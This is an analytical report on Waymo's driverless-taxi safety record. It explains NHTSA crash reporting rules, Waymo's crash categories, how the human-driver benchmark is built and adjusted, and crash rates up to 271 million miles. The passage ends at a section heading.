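# Waymo's safety record at 200 million autonomous miles

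## Waymo's driverless service and how its crashes are reported

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service in American cities. On 23 February 2026 the company announced that its fleet had covered 200 million miles without a human driver aboard, as Stocktwits' *Alphabet’s Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone* reported. That is enough distance to compare the cars' crashes with those of human drivers on the same streets. But crash counts are a poor measure of whether the cars delay traffic and block roads by braking early, giving way and stopping when in doubt.

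### The service

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, outlines Waymo's history in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The company began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and made a limited start in Austin in 2024. By October 2026 it operated some 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026) in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. The fleet had just over 3,000 vehicles in February. Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

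In April 2026, Waymo said it was providing more than half a million trips a week across the 11 cities it then served, according to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026). California alone accounted for about 357,000 rides a week in September, a state record, according to regulator data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). In March, Waymo (2026) reported driving over 4 million miles a week. The fleet has grown by about a third since February, so the weekly distance is probably higher now. The running total had passed 300 million miles by late October, according to Fraga's *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (2026).

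Waymo calls these rider-only miles. The name is slightly misleading because it covers every mile without a human driver in the car, whether or not a passenger is aboard. Hubbard notes that in California the cars are now empty for nearly half of these miles.

Waymo's safety record covers fewer places than its service does. Its latest figures, which run to June 2026, cover 271.3 million rider-only miles: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. They don't yet include any miles from Miami, Dallas or the other newer cities. The comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to show much about its safety there.

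In some difficult or unusual situations, the car's software can contact a human agent, who supplies information about the surroundings but does not steer. Waymo calls this remote assistance, and cites an independent audit that found the programme in line with industry practice. Waiting for an agent's answer mainly affects the traffic behind the car. Miles on which an agent helped still count as rider-only miles, so the crash record reflects the performance of the cars and the remote agents together.

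### From contact to federal report

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has required named companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order (SGO). NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in property damage, injury or death. This can include a car rolling into the back of a Waymo stopped at a red light. Companies must report a crash if the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving, was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over, so switching the system off just before a collision does not remove the duty.

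The deadline runs from when the company has "notice" of the crash, which NHTSA defines broadly to include data from the car, a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't verified the facts. Waymo then has five days to report the crash if anyone was killed or taken to hospital for treatment, if a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit, or if any vehicle involved had an airbag deploy or needed towing.

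The bump at the red light meets none of those conditions. It falls under a slower rule, which requires a report by the fifteenth of the following month, and only if the property damage will probably exceed $1,000. Below that amount, a company must still report a crash if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. A $300 scratch must therefore be reported if the Waymo rolled forward into the car ahead, but not if the driver behind hit the Waymo.

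This asymmetry dates from June 2025. Before then, companies had to report a crash with any amount of property damage. In *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley gives the example of another vehicle hitting a driverless car and causing less than $1,000 in damage and nothing more serious. The old order required a report of that crash, and the new one does not. A fall in the number of reports after mid-2025 may therefore be due partly to the rule change and partly to the driving. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that it stopped comparing minor-damage crashes with human rates because no human data set has the same asymmetric threshold. Waymo already considered that comparison its least reliable.

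Waymo expects the change not to affect its injury and airbag figures, and states that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury. The order's wording does not quite require that. Neither deadline applies if another driver bumps a Waymo, does less than $1,000 of damage and gives someone a sore neck that never leads to a hospital visit. Few crashes will fit that description because, as IIHS points out, the sensors on driverless cars are expensive, and a light knock can push the damage past the threshold. For those few crashes, though, the injury count since June 2025 relies on Waymo reporting more than it has to.

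The company writes the report itself. NHTSA publishes what it receives, adding only five administrative fields such as a report number and a version number, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A company that learns something materially new about a serious crash must file an update, but it has no duty to seek further details. It may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential, including the narrative of what happened. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can bring a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a ceiling of about $139 million for a related series of violations. These penalties give Waymo a strong reason to file, but they do less to ensure that the emphasis and wording are fair, since the public reads the company's own account of each crash.

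### From report to crash category

Waymo sorts NHTSA's published crash reports by outcome for its Safety Impact Data Hub, the web page where it compares its record with that of human drivers. It classifies each crash by the worst outcome for anyone in the whole crash sequence, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, so that the figures don't depend only on what happened to its own passengers.

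An any-injury crash is one in which anyone was reported injured. A crash counts if its entry for highest alleged severity on the federal form is "minor", "moderate", "serious" or "fatality". At first Waymo left out crashes with the entry "unknown". In October 2024 it began to read the narratives of those reports and include any that mentioned an injury, which added four crashes from earlier releases. Waymo credits two outside readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, with prompting some of the changes it made then.

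The same review added a more unusual case. A minibike rider lost control and fell off in the lane beside a Waymo, and the riderless bike tumbled into the car's path. The federal report listed no injuries because the contact with the Waymo had hurt nobody. Waymo interpreted its own rule to its disadvantage and counted the crash anyway, reasoning that a human crash database would have recorded an injury in the same sequence of events.

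An airbag crash is one in which an airbag deploys in any vehicle involved. Waymo's staff also check video for airbag deployments in third vehicles that the report may have missed. Counting these crashes requires no judgement about who is in pain. It also helps show whether empty cars account for Waymo's lower injury rate. A human-driven car always holds at least one person who can get hurt, while a Waymo on its way to a pick-up or a charging depot may hold none, which by itself would lower the injury count. Airbags in a Waymo deploy whether or not anyone is in the seats. Waymo points out that its airbag and injury rates are below the human rates by similar margins, and concludes that empty cars are unlikely to explain much of the gap. That inference is reasonable, but it does not measure how much of the gap they explain.

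Waymo uses police reports to decide which crashes count as serious-injury-or-worse, so that its figures are comparable with the human ones, which come from police records. US police commonly grade injuries on the KABCO scale, where K means killed and A means an incapacitating injury. When a federal report alleges a serious or fatal injury, Waymo files a public records request for the police report and counts the crash if the officer recorded a K or an A for anyone involved.

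This method has two weaknesses. First, Waymo describes requesting police reports only when its own federal report lists the injury as "serious" or "fatality", so the count would apparently miss a crash that the company filed as "moderate" but an officer graded A. Second, if no police report has arrived by the time of publication, Waymo marks the crash as "unknown" for this category, and the status may change in a later release. Because the serious-injury count is in single figures even after 271 million miles, one or two unresolved cases could shift the rate noticeably.

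### What the comparison leaves out

The comparison excludes some crashes in the federal data. NHTSA treats a car as involved if it contributed, or allegedly contributed, to someone else's collision by steering, braking or accelerating, even if it touched nothing. Waymo must report these crashes but leaves them out of its rates. It also leaves out crashes in which another vehicle hits a Waymo that is in a valid parking space with its software active and its transmission in park. A valid space is a marked space or a spot within 18 inches of the kerb. One federal report from the 2025 data involved two Waymos, one of which did not count as a vehicle in transport because it was validly parked.

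Both exclusions follow from how police record human crashes. A police database does not list a car that nobody touched, and it treats a parked car as a fixed object, like a lamp post. Excluding these cases makes sense for a comparison of rates, because Waymo would otherwise be counting events that the human figures omit.

Waymo's crash rate leaves out collisions between other vehicles, even if a Waymo's caution provoked them. If a Waymo brakes hard for no good reason and two cars behind it collide with each other, Waymo's rate omits the crash, just as a human driver's rate would. The figures therefore can't show whether driverless cars provoke such crashes more often than people do. If a Waymo stops in a live traffic lane and another vehicle runs into it, Waymo does count the crash.

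### Why raw counts mislead

Journalists and officials often quote the raw federal crash totals, which look alarming. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists 927 automated vehicle crashes that companies reported in the 12 months before a June 2026 hearing. It also counts 218 injury crashes since 2021 across all companies, 183 of them minor, out of more than 2,000 reported crashes in California, Arizona and Texas. About nine in ten reported crashes therefore involved no reported injury.

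Many of Waymo's reported collisions barely moved the vehicles. Crash investigators measure a collision's severity by how much it changes a vehicle's speed, or delta-V, which is among the best predictors of injury when vehicles collide. Waymo estimates delta-V from the car's sensor data with a standard momentum model. In 41% of its reported collisions, the larger of the two vehicles' speed changes was below 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches. The share ranges from 34% in Austin to 43% in San Francisco. These figures exclude crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a slow impact can still harm. Waymo gives no comparable figure for human drivers because people seldom report such minor collisions and nobody can estimate their number with confidence.

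IIHS ran into the same difficulty when it examined reports that several companies had filed between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers first removed hundreds of duplicate records. They then excluded about a quarter of the reported crashes because they happened off public roads, happened without the automation engaged, or were not real crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have called the police for only 22% of the remaining 736. Under the old rules, a car that scraped its underside while entering a parking lot counted as a crash. Human drivers rarely report scrapes like that, and around half of all their crashes go unreported. Dividing a company's federal reports by its miles and comparing the result with police statistics therefore compares nearly all of the company's crashes with only some of those involving human drivers.

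Crash totals also rise with the size of a fleet, so Waymo reports its crashes as incidents per million miles (IPMM). This rate is the number of its vehicles involved in a given kind of crash, divided by the miles driven in millions. For example, about 180 vehicles in any-injury crashes over 271.3 million miles gives a rate of 0.67.

The crash rates here count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A Waymo that travels 100 miles and then collides with someone else's car has the same record as either driver, but comparing its rate with one crash per 200 miles would wrongly suggest that it crashes twice as often. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so the error is large. It is also easy to make, because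 agencies usually publish the number of crashes and not the number of vehicles in them.

Waymo gives all these rates "regardless of who was at fault". A crash in which a Waymo was stopped at a red light counts the same as one in which it ran the light. The figures for human drivers also include crashes regardless of fault. Waymo declines to publish its own view of who was at fault because, it says, fault is a legal determination.

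### What outsiders can check

Waymo offers four data files for download, along with release notes and links to older versions. The first gives rider-only miles by city. The second lists each crash with its federal report number, date, place and outcome categories. The third has the crash counts, the human crash rates and the comparisons between them, and the fourth breaks down miles and human crashes by map cell, each about half a square mile. NHTSA posts the federal reports separately every month.

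Outsiders can match a crash in Waymo's list to its federal report, read the narrative, dispute the category and recompute the rates. Such scrutiny led to the corrections of October 2024. A determined researcher could also request the police reports.

Outsiders cannot check other information that Waymo reports. They do not have the video, the sensor data behind the speed-change estimates, or the internal records Waymo uses to judge whether the police probably took a report. Most importantly, they cannot confirm how many miles its cars have driven. Federal rules do not require companies to disclose their mileage or fleet size, and NHTSA warns that its crash counts are not adjusted for either. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. According to IIHS, the other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate how often their cars crash.

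Federal crash reports don't include the miles Waymo's cars have driven, so crash rates based on them depend on mileage estimates. In an actuarial study, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) used 648 federal reports of Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. Jang estimated a total of 116 million miles from Waymo's announcements and split it according to each city's share of all miles up to the end of 2025. This gave Austin 7.3 million miles and the highest rate of the four cities, 10.15 reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's later figures imply that its cars covered about 10 million miles in Austin in the first half of 2026 alone, so the true rate there was probably well below Jang's.

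California requires more reporting than the federal government does. Data from the state's Public Utilities Commission already cover Waymo's rides and miles there, and the Department of Motor Vehicles has required yearly mileage reports for vehicles in testing since 2018. In April 2026 the department finalised regulations that extend mileage reporting to vehicles in commercial service, though companies still supply the figures themselves. The regulations also require companies with any type of permit to file crash reports with the state in the federal format, even if the federal government drops its own requirement, which currently runs for three years from April 2025.

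## How the human benchmark is built

No government agency publishes a human crash rate for the streets where Waymo drives, so Waymo's researchers build one from public records. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic method. Another Waymo paper added an adjustment for location in 2024, and Kusano and colleagues broke the comparison down by type of crash in 2025. Waymo did all of this work itself, but outsiders can repeat it because the underlying data are public.

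### From police records to a crash rate

The calculation starts with the crashes that police recorded in each county in 2022. Arizona has complete records for Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix. California's statewide records are meant to be complete only for crashes that injured someone, and some local police forces report few or no damage-only crashes to the state. Waymo mentions this gap in explaining why it removed police-reported crashes from its main results page.

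State agencies also estimate how many miles people drive in each county. Scanlon and colleagues cut both the crashes and the miles down to driving that resembles Waymo's. They keep cars, vans and light trucks and drop heavy vehicles and motorcycles, although a car that hits a motorcyclist still counts. They also keep surface streets and drop freeways. The human rate is then:

crashed vehicles ÷ millions of miles driven

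For San Francisco County, the steps give these figures:

| Step | Crashed vehicles | Million miles | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles, all roads | 9,482 | 2,239 | 4.24 |
| Passenger vehicles, all roads | 8,492 | 1,932 | 4.39 |
| Passenger vehicles, surface streets | 5,049 | 862 | 5.86 |
| The same, any-injury crashes only | 3,426 | 862 | 3.98 |
| The same, with unreported crashes added | 5,015 | 862 | 5.82 |

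The human benchmark is a rate of crashed vehicles, to match Waymo's own rate. Nationally, police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Scanlon and colleagues list five earlier studies that compared the crash rate of driverless cars with human crashes per mile instead of crashed vehicles per mile, which made human drivers look much safer than they were.

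### Freeways

Excluding freeways raises the human crash rate. In San Francisco, freeways carried 55% of passenger-vehicle miles but accounted for only 41% of the crashed vehicles, so the police-reported rate is a third higher without them. In Maricopa County it is 10% higher. Including freeways would understate the human crash rate on city streets.

Freeway miles also have to be excluded from Waymo's own total, and it is hard to tell whether they are. Waymo says the comparison covers only surface streets, but its published results match a calculation over all 271.3 million rider-only miles, and its mileage file has no separate entry for freeways. Either that total already excludes freeway driving, or it includes some relatively easy miles that lower Waymo's crash rate. The effect is probably small, since Waymo calls its freeway mileage limited. If freeways made up 5% of the total and had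 no injury crashes, Waymo's any-injury crash rate on surface streets would be 0.71 per million miles instead of 0.67, and its reduction relative to the human benchmark would be 81% instead of 82%.

In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues have since calculated human crash rates for freeways too. Waymo plans to report freeways and surface streets separately once it has driven enough freeway miles. For now, the comparison can't show how the cars' failures on freeways differ from those of human drivers.

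### Crashes the police never record

Waymo has to report nearly every injury crash, while many human drivers never call the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, so police records contain only 68% of them. To estimate the full number, Waymo divides:

corrected rate = police rate ÷ (1 − share unreported) = police rate ÷ 0.68

This raises the human any-injury rate by 47%. Scanlon and colleagues don't adjust the count of fatal crashes because they assume police record all of them.

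Without the correction, the any-injury benchmark for all cities falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to about 74%. The table gives the same comparison for the four cities where Waymo has driven most.

| City | Waymo rate | Human rate, corrected | Reduction | Human rate, police reports only | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 1.33 | 58% |
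| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 4.56 | 85% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 1.69 | 49% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 2.21 | 76% |

The correction matters most where Waymo's lead is smallest. In Los Angeles, the reduction drops from about two-thirds to a half without it. But the uncorrected figures are biased against Waymo, because they compare every injury alleged in a Waymo crash with only the human crashes reported to police. Scanlon and colleagues recommend giving both versions so readers can see the range. Waymo shows the corrected version on its web page and provides the uncorrected one in a downloadable file.

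The 32% is a rough figure. It comes from a national telephone survey, insurance records and other sources, some more than a decade old, and reporting habits differ from place to place. Waymo acknowledges this, but its confidence intervals reflect only random variation in the number of crashes, so the true uncertainty about the any-injury comparison is wider than the published range.

Waymo does not adjust the airbag and serious-injury-or-worse benchmarks for underreporting. It explains that nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported. For serious injuries, San Francisco's health department compared hospital and police records and found no police report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants, 28% of pedestrians and 33% of cyclists. The human serious-injury benchmark is therefore probably too low, which makes Waymo's record look worse by comparison.

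The correction for unreported crashes is too uncertain to be of much use when the damage is minor. Scanlon and colleagues tried two published estimates of how many damage-only crashes go unreported, which gave national rates of 8.9 and 19.8 crashed vehicles per million miles. They also calculated a rate for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, but advise against using it because a driverless car may need a tow after slight damage to a sensor. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) lists the towing problem among the pitfalls of comparing driverless cars with human drivers, along with the effect of empty cars on injury counts.

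### Weighting by where Waymo drives

A county's average crash rate hides large differences between neighbourhoods. Suppose people drive 25 million miles a year in a city centre, where 200 vehicles crash, and 75 million miles in the suburbs, where 225 crash. The rate is 8 per million miles in the centre and 3 in the suburbs, while the rate for the whole county is 425 ÷ 100, or 4.25.

Suppose a taxi fleet drives 60% of its miles in the centre and crashes as often as local people do in each zone. Its overall rate will be 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0. That is 41% above the county average for human drivers, even though the fleet drives just as well as they do. Location weighting corrects this by using 6.0 as the human benchmark.

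Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, do the same sum with a grid of half-square-mile map cells:

weighted benchmark = sum of (Waymo's miles in a cell × human crash rate in that cell) ÷ Waymo's total miles

Adjusting for where Waymo drives raised the any-injury benchmark by 38% in San Francisco, 34% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix, because Waymo's trips cluster in busy commercial districts. These figures cover the 21.9 million rider-only miles that Waymo had driven in the three cities by June 2024. The adjustment doesn't always help Waymo, since it left the serious-injury benchmark in Los Angeles practically unchanged.

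Waymo added location weighting to its published results in October 2024, which raised the overall any-injury benchmark from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. That made its record look better, but the reasoning is sound, and outsiders can check the calculation using Waymo's cell-by-cell data. The cell rates are only approximate because police often record crash locations imprecisely and the traffic data Chen and colleagues used lack street-by-street counts for many local roads. They argue that coarse cells tend to make the adjustment too small, because each cell averages busy streets with quiet ones.

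Removing both adjustments gives a rough floor for the benchmark. If location weighting still raises the any-injury benchmark by 29%, as it did in 2024, the benchmark would be about 2.9 without that weighting and about 2.0 without either adjustment. Waymo's rate would still be 66% below the 2.0 benchmark, so just under a fifth of the headline reduction depends on the adjustments.

### Why San Francisco's benchmark is so high, and why it moves

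San Francisco's any-injury benchmark, 6.71 per million miles, is over three times Phoenix's 1.95. Most of the gap appears in the police records before any correction or weighting. In 2022, those unadjusted rates were 3.98 in San Francisco County and 1.24 in Maricopa County. San Francisco County is entirely dense city, while Maricopa County includes large suburban areas.

The gap varies by type of crash. San Francisco's serious-injury rate was also about three times Maricopa's, but its rate of airbag crashes was only 1.4 times as high. One would expect this in a crowded city where cars hit pedestrians and cyclists at moderate speeds, since such collisions injure people without setting off airbags. Differences in how readily police record minor injuries could also contribute, and the published rates can't separate the two explanations.

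San Francisco also has a large influence on the national result. Waymo weights each city's benchmark by its own mileage there, which implies that human drivers would have had about 1,020 any-injury crashes over the same 271.3 million miles. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of those expected crashes. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.5 any-injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be about 73%.

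The San Francisco benchmark fell from 7.47 in Waymo's figures through December 2025 to 7.25 in those through March 2026 and 6.71 in those through June. This could happen without any change in human driving, because the benchmark weights each area by its share of Waymo's miles. In the two-zone example, if the share of the fleet's miles driven in the centre fell from 60% to 40%, the benchmark would drop from 6.0 to 5.0.

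Waymo (2026) reported that it had connected its service area across the San Francisco Bay Area and begun serving airports, which probably added miles on quieter roads. The average benchmark fell from 7.25 to 6.71. For the 15 million miles added there between April and June to cause that fall, their benchmark must have averaged only about 4.3. This assumes Waymo used the same human data for both releases. If it updated the data, the update caused some of the fall.

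In the service's early days, weighting made the benchmark lower than the city average, because Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 miles in San Francisco around the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes. The benchmark rose above the average as the cars moved into the busier north-east.

### Time of day, weather and the age of the data

Waymo's main results don't adjust for time of day. Chen and colleagues found that 40% of Waymo's San Francisco miles were driven between 6.30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24% of human miles in 2016, the latest year with suitable data. Human crash rates are higher at night, so adjusting for time of day alone raised the city's any-injury benchmark by 5% and its airbag benchmark by 16%.

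*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses newer traffic data to adjust for location, hour and weekday together. It compares 127 million Waymo miles, driven up to September 2025, with human crashes from 2023. People who drove in the same places and at the same times as Waymo would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall average, depending on the type of crash. Against this benchmark, Waymo's crash rate was 82% lower for any-injury crashes, 86% lower for airbag crashes and 90% lower for serious-injury-or-worse crashes. These reductions are close to Waymo's regular results, so leaving out the time of day does not seem to inflate those results.

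Two other gaps could favour Waymo. According to Chen and colleagues, its cars did not operate in the heaviest fog, rain or blowing sand in 2024, but the benchmark includes human drivers' crashes in such weather. Such weather is rare in the cities they studied, so this probably matters little. The age of the human data may matter more. Waymo's releases up to September 2025 all used human crashes from 2022, although the company drove most of its miles later. If human crash rates have fallen since then, the benchmark is too high. Scanlon and colleagues advise caution about comparing different years for this reason.

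### Which human drivers?

Night-time crash rates are high partly because more people drive drunk or tired then, so adjusting the benchmark for the hour gives those drivers more weight. The main dispute about the benchmark is over its inclusion of all drivers. Critics object that an average that includes drunk, speeding and distracted drivers is a low bar. Someone choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi expects the taxi driver to be sober. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) raises a similar doubt about the cars in the benchmark, suggesting that Waymo's numbers might look less impressive against new cars with modern driver assistance.

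Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on road safety under current conditions, in which some people drive drunk or distracted and a Waymo trip may replace one of theirs. Researchers judged electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking in the same way. Waymo also argues that calculating a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles people drive in that condition. Nobody records this, and a driver's attention can change from one mile to the next.

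This benchmark is a good way to judge whether replacing average human driving with Waymo's would reduce injuries, but it doesn't show whether the car drives better than a careful driver. Scanlon and colleagues accept that a stricter benchmark may come closer to what society expects of a competent driver. They cite Goodall, who proposed a way to estimate the crash rate of a "model driver" who is always sober, rested and attentive. Waymo uses such a standard when it tests how its software responds to individual dangerous situations, comparing the car with a simulated driver who is unimpaired and watching the hazard. However, it has not used that standard to produce a crash rate.

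Waymo's any-injury rate is 18% of the human average. Careful drivers could match that rate only if they made up no more than 18% of the vehicles in injury crashes, even if they drove nearly all the miles. Impaired or careless drivers would have to make up the other 82%, or 74% without the underreporting correction. Drunk drivers alone can't plausibly account for that many, especially since careful drivers can still be hit by someone else. But it is much less certain that Waymo has a lower injury rate than a driver who is always sober and never tired, speeding or distracted.

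Professional drivers are a more practical comparison for a taxi service, but the data are poor. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* describes a University of Michigan study of 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving. Cruise, which was then running its own robotaxis, supported the study and used it as its main benchmark. The study put the rate in San Francisco at 64.9 crashes per million miles. Scanlon and colleagues' estimates for crashes with any damage or injury in the city are between 10.5 and 17.6 per million miles. They note that the Michigan team's threshold for counting a crash is unclear, so the higher rate may include many very minor collisions. It therefore doesn't show that professionals are worse than other drivers and can't be compared with Waymo's injury rate.

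According to Jang's summary of the research, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless Waymo and Cruise cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco, so some comparison with ride-hail drivers is possible. But Waymo says no public source gives ride-hail drivers' crashes and miles for the full range of outcomes it reports. Until ride-hail companies release such data, Waymo's results can't show whether a Waymo is safer than an Uber.

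### What the RAVE checklist asks for

*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) sets out recommendations for retrospective studies that compare automated vehicles with human drivers. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, and the paper's 15 authors include researchers from Waymo, IIHS and universities. It recommends matching the crashes and miles on each side as closely as the available data allow, and accounting for anything else that could bias the result. Its recommendations also led Waymo to start counting injuries of unknown severity in 2024.

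Another recommendation is to report crashes per mile instead of miles between crashes. Suppose one driverless system goes 1 million miles between crashes where people go 750,000, and another goes 500,000 where people go 250,000. The first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than people and the second has 50% fewer, but both go 250,000 more miles between crashes than people do.

Waymo says its method follows the checklist, which is becoming an international standard. The company published an item-by-item assessment with the 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues, which makes its choices easier to inspect. But Waymo's researchers helped write the checklist and assessed their own work against it, so the assessment does not replace an outside replication.

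## What the crash rates show from 7 million to 271 million miles

Over 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 95% fewer serious-injury-or-worse crashes than the human benchmark, 82% fewer airbag crashes and 82% fewer any-injury crashes. Waymo announced these figures on 24 September 2026, and its results page had nothing newer in late November. Data through September will probably appear later in December, because the equivalent release a year earlier came out in the middle of that month, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025).

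### The newest figures

Each cell below gives Waymo's rate, then the human benchmark, both in crashed vehicles per million miles. The brackets show the reduction, which Waymo calculates from unrounded rates.

| Area | Million miles | Serious injury or worse | Airbag in any vehicle | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.01 vs 0.21 (95%) | 0.29 vs 1.61 (82%) | 0.67 vs 3.77 (82%) |
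| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 vs 0.10 (90%) | 0.30 vs 1.32 (77%) | 0.56 vs 1.95 (71%) |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.02 vs 0.39 (94%) | 0.32 vs 1.93 (84%) | 0.67 vs 6.71 (90%) |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 vs 0.15 (100%) | 0.28 vs 1.23 (77%) | 0.86 vs 2.49 (65%) |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 vs 0.17 (100%) | 0.24 vs 2.32 (90%) | 0.52 vs 3.25 (84%) |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 vs 0.22 (100%) | 0.23 vs 2.77 (92%) | 0.81 vs 6.44 (87%) |

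Waymo's any-injury crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. A city's percentage reduction therefore depends heavily on how often its human drivers crash, and a larger reduction doesn't necessarily mean that Waymo's cars drive better there.

Waymo also counts crashes in which its own car's airbags deployed. There were about 13 such crashes, 95% fewer than the roughly 290 expected from human drivers. So in most of the 80 or so airbag crashes, only another vehicle's airbags deployed. That is encouraging for passengers, although airbags may not deploy when a car is hit from behind, even if someone inside is hurt.

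### Either side of 200 million miles

Waymo's data releases through December 2025 and March 2026 fall on either side of 200 million miles, and it published none at exactly that mileage. Its results page gives percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which can be used to calculate the crash counts. If 841 fewer any-injury crashes is a reduction of 82.12%, human drivers would have had 841 ÷ 0.8212, or 1,024, and Waymo had 183.

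| | Through December 2025 | Through March 2026 | Through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million miles | 170.7 | 220.6 | 271.3 |
| Serious injury or worse: Waymo / expected | 3 / 38 (92% fewer) | 3 / 50 (94% fewer) | 3 / 58 (95% fewer) |
| Airbag: Waymo / expected | 48 / 278 (83% fewer) | 66 / 371 (82% fewer) | 80 / 437 (82% fewer) |
| Any injury: Waymo / expected | 122 / 666 (82% fewer) | 156 / 863 (82% fewer) | 183 / 1,024 (82% fewer) |

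The airbag and any-injury reductions barely changed while the total distance grew by 59%. Waymo (2026) emphasized this consistency in June because it had expanded its service and added Atlanta to the comparison in the meantime. In the announcement, Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, says the similar results across locations strengthen the conclusions. This similarity makes it less likely that one unusual city explains the whole result.

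Waymo's reduction in serious-injury crashes rose from 92% to 95% because its total stayed at three over about 100 million additional miles. Average human drivers would have had about 20 such crashes over that distance.

However, this count is also the most provisional, because it omits crashes for which Waymo is still waiting for a police report, and those are likely to be recent. Waymo first noted this on its page with the data through March 2026, but the page doesn't show how many there are. If three of them turned out to be serious, the total would be six and the reduction would be 90%.

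The serious-injury category is also narrower than it may sound, because Waymo's published rule counts only crashes in which the police recorded an incapacitating or fatal injury. Someone who went to hospital with a lesser injury would appear only in the any-injury figures. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) reports that Kristofer Kusano, a senior researcher at Waymo, described serious-injury crashes more broadly, as those that send people to hospital.

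### Earlier results

Waymo's first comparison of this kind covered 7.1 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles through October 2023. It included every crash, regardless of the Waymo vehicle's role (Waymo, 2023). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that the published paper (Kusano et al., 2024) found an 80% lower rate of any-injury crashes and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes.

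When Waymo launched its Safety Impact Data Hub in September 2024, the distance had roughly tripled to 22 million miles. The Washington Times (2024) reported reductions of 73% for injury crashes, 48% for police-reported crashes and 84% for airbag crashes. The reduction in injury crashes was smaller than the year before, but it was based on many more miles.

The location weighting Waymo introduced in October 2024 raised the any-injury benchmark by 29%, the police-reported benchmark by 22% and the airbag benchmark by 18%, according to Waymo's release notes (2025). The new weighting alone would have turned September's 73% reduction into about 79%, since 0.27 ÷ 1.29 is 0.21. About two-thirds of the apparent improvement from 73% to today's 82% therefore comes from the change in method, so results from before October 2024 don't belong on the same trend line as current ones.

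Kusano and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles. The business professor Ethan Mollick thought the 85% reduction in serious injuries from this stage should be front-page news, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. By mid-2025, at nearly 100 million miles, the reductions were 91% for serious-injury-or-worse crashes and 80% for any-injury crashes. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin spent weeks working through that data release, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025).

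In June 2025, Waymo removed police-reported crashes from its main results page because of gaps in California's records. These crashes had shown the smallest reduction of the outcomes featured there, so the page now shows only the stronger results.

### How much three crashes can show

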